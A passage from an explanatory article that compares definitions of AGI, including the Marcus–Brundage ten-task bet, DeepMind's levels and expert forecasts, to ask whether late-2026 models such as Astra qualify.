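The AGI Society also includes ten tasks that Marcus referred to when he answered Huang. They come from *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. The two men agreed that success on at least eight of the ten would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. The right-hand column below is a rough judgement of who could do each task and is not part of the bet.

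| Task | People who could do it |
|---|---|
| Watch a new film, follow the plot and answer questions about it without inventing anything | Most adults |
| Read a new novel and do the same | Most regular readers |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious falsehoods | Competent journalists |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Most regular players |
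| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Competent lawyers |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Few programmers, if any |
| Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help | A handful of authors |
| Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, with little or no human help | A handful of screenwriters |
| Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help | A handful of scientists |
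| Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check | A few specialists, slowly |

Three of the ten tasks require work of prize-winning quality. A system that passed the other seven would still need at least one Pulitzer, Oscar or Nobel-level achievement to reach the required eight. It could outperform nine in ten novelists, screenwriters and scientists and still fail. Forrester, a business research company, similarly complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. It adds that Marcus had helped to write *A Definition of AGI*, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult, and then moved the discussion to this harder list.

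In other respects the list is easier than Level 3. Most people can understand a film, and the list doesn't require a system to do it better than they do. It also doesn't include keeping a skill for months or knowing when to ask for help.

Some of Astra's results are relevant to the tasks but do not establish whether it can do them. ARC-AGI-3 resembles the video-game task, but its games are small and deliberately simple. The Navier–Stokes work resembles the task about proofs, but that task covers "arbitrary proofs from the literature", and formalising a single hard result at great expense would not show that a system can do it routinely.

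### How the verdict changes with the definition

Anyone who asks whether late-2026 models are AGI will get a different answer from almost every definition.

| Standard | What it requires | How the latest evidence compares |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' expert tier | Olympiad medals, PhD-level problem solving, competent creative and practical reasoning | Chen and colleagues said in February that models had met it |
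| *A Definition of AGI* | A well-educated adult's proficiency in ten abilities | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, before Astra existed |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | None of six recent models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee |
| Marcus and Brundage's list | At least eight of ten tasks, including some prize-level work | Marcus rejects the claim that Astra is AGI |
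| Level 3 (Expert) | The 90th percentile of skilled adults on most non-physical tasks | Strong results in mathematics, but measured ranks in few fields |

People who give opposite answers may therefore agree about what Astra can do. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that AI is likely to combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others, rather than approach and then pass people along a single line of intelligence. If so, the answer will depend on which domains a standard emphasises.

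Google DeepMind could reduce the confusion by rating current models on its own scale, but it doesn't seem to have published new ratings since 2023. *What General Intelligence Requires* (July 2026) still cites the 2023 ratings. The measurement protocol that Burnell and colleagues published in March doesn't include scores for any real system either.

Forrester's judgment that AGI has arrived but is "just barely competent" is the closest thing to an outside rating. If Forrester means "competent" in DeepMind's sense, it accepts Huang's announcement but still places Astra one level below Expert.

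The Forecasting Research Institute uses a standard close to Level 3 but stricter. For its panel, AGI means a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Level 3 requires success on most tasks, not in every occupation, and compares the system with everyone who has the relevant skill, not just professionals. A system that outperformed 85% of professional translators and 95% of professionals in every other mainly non-physical occupation could qualify for Level 3 but would not meet the panel's definition.

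In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. An expert who gave both median answers would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5), not 50%. The panel answered in April and May, several months before Astra's release. Because the standard is so demanding, the forecast doesn't show when experts expect Level 3.

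In October 2026, the paper *Why machines will still not rule the world* argued that AGI is impossible and defended this view against two objections. The theoretical objection draws on results such as the universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough neural network can match any continuous function as closely as desired over a limited range of inputs. If human thinking is such a function, some network could reproduce it. The empirical objection is that rising benchmark scores show machines acquiring general abilities step by step.

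The paper's answer to the theoretical objection is somewhat persuasive, because a proof that a network exists doesn't show how to find it or how much data that would take. The paper also argues that recent audits of benchmarks seriously undermine the empirical evidence. Audits such as OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Pro do make many scores less trustworthy. But a broken test can hide a real ability as easily as it can create the appearance of one, so it doesn't settle whether the ability exists, and it doesn't support the claim that AGI is impossible.
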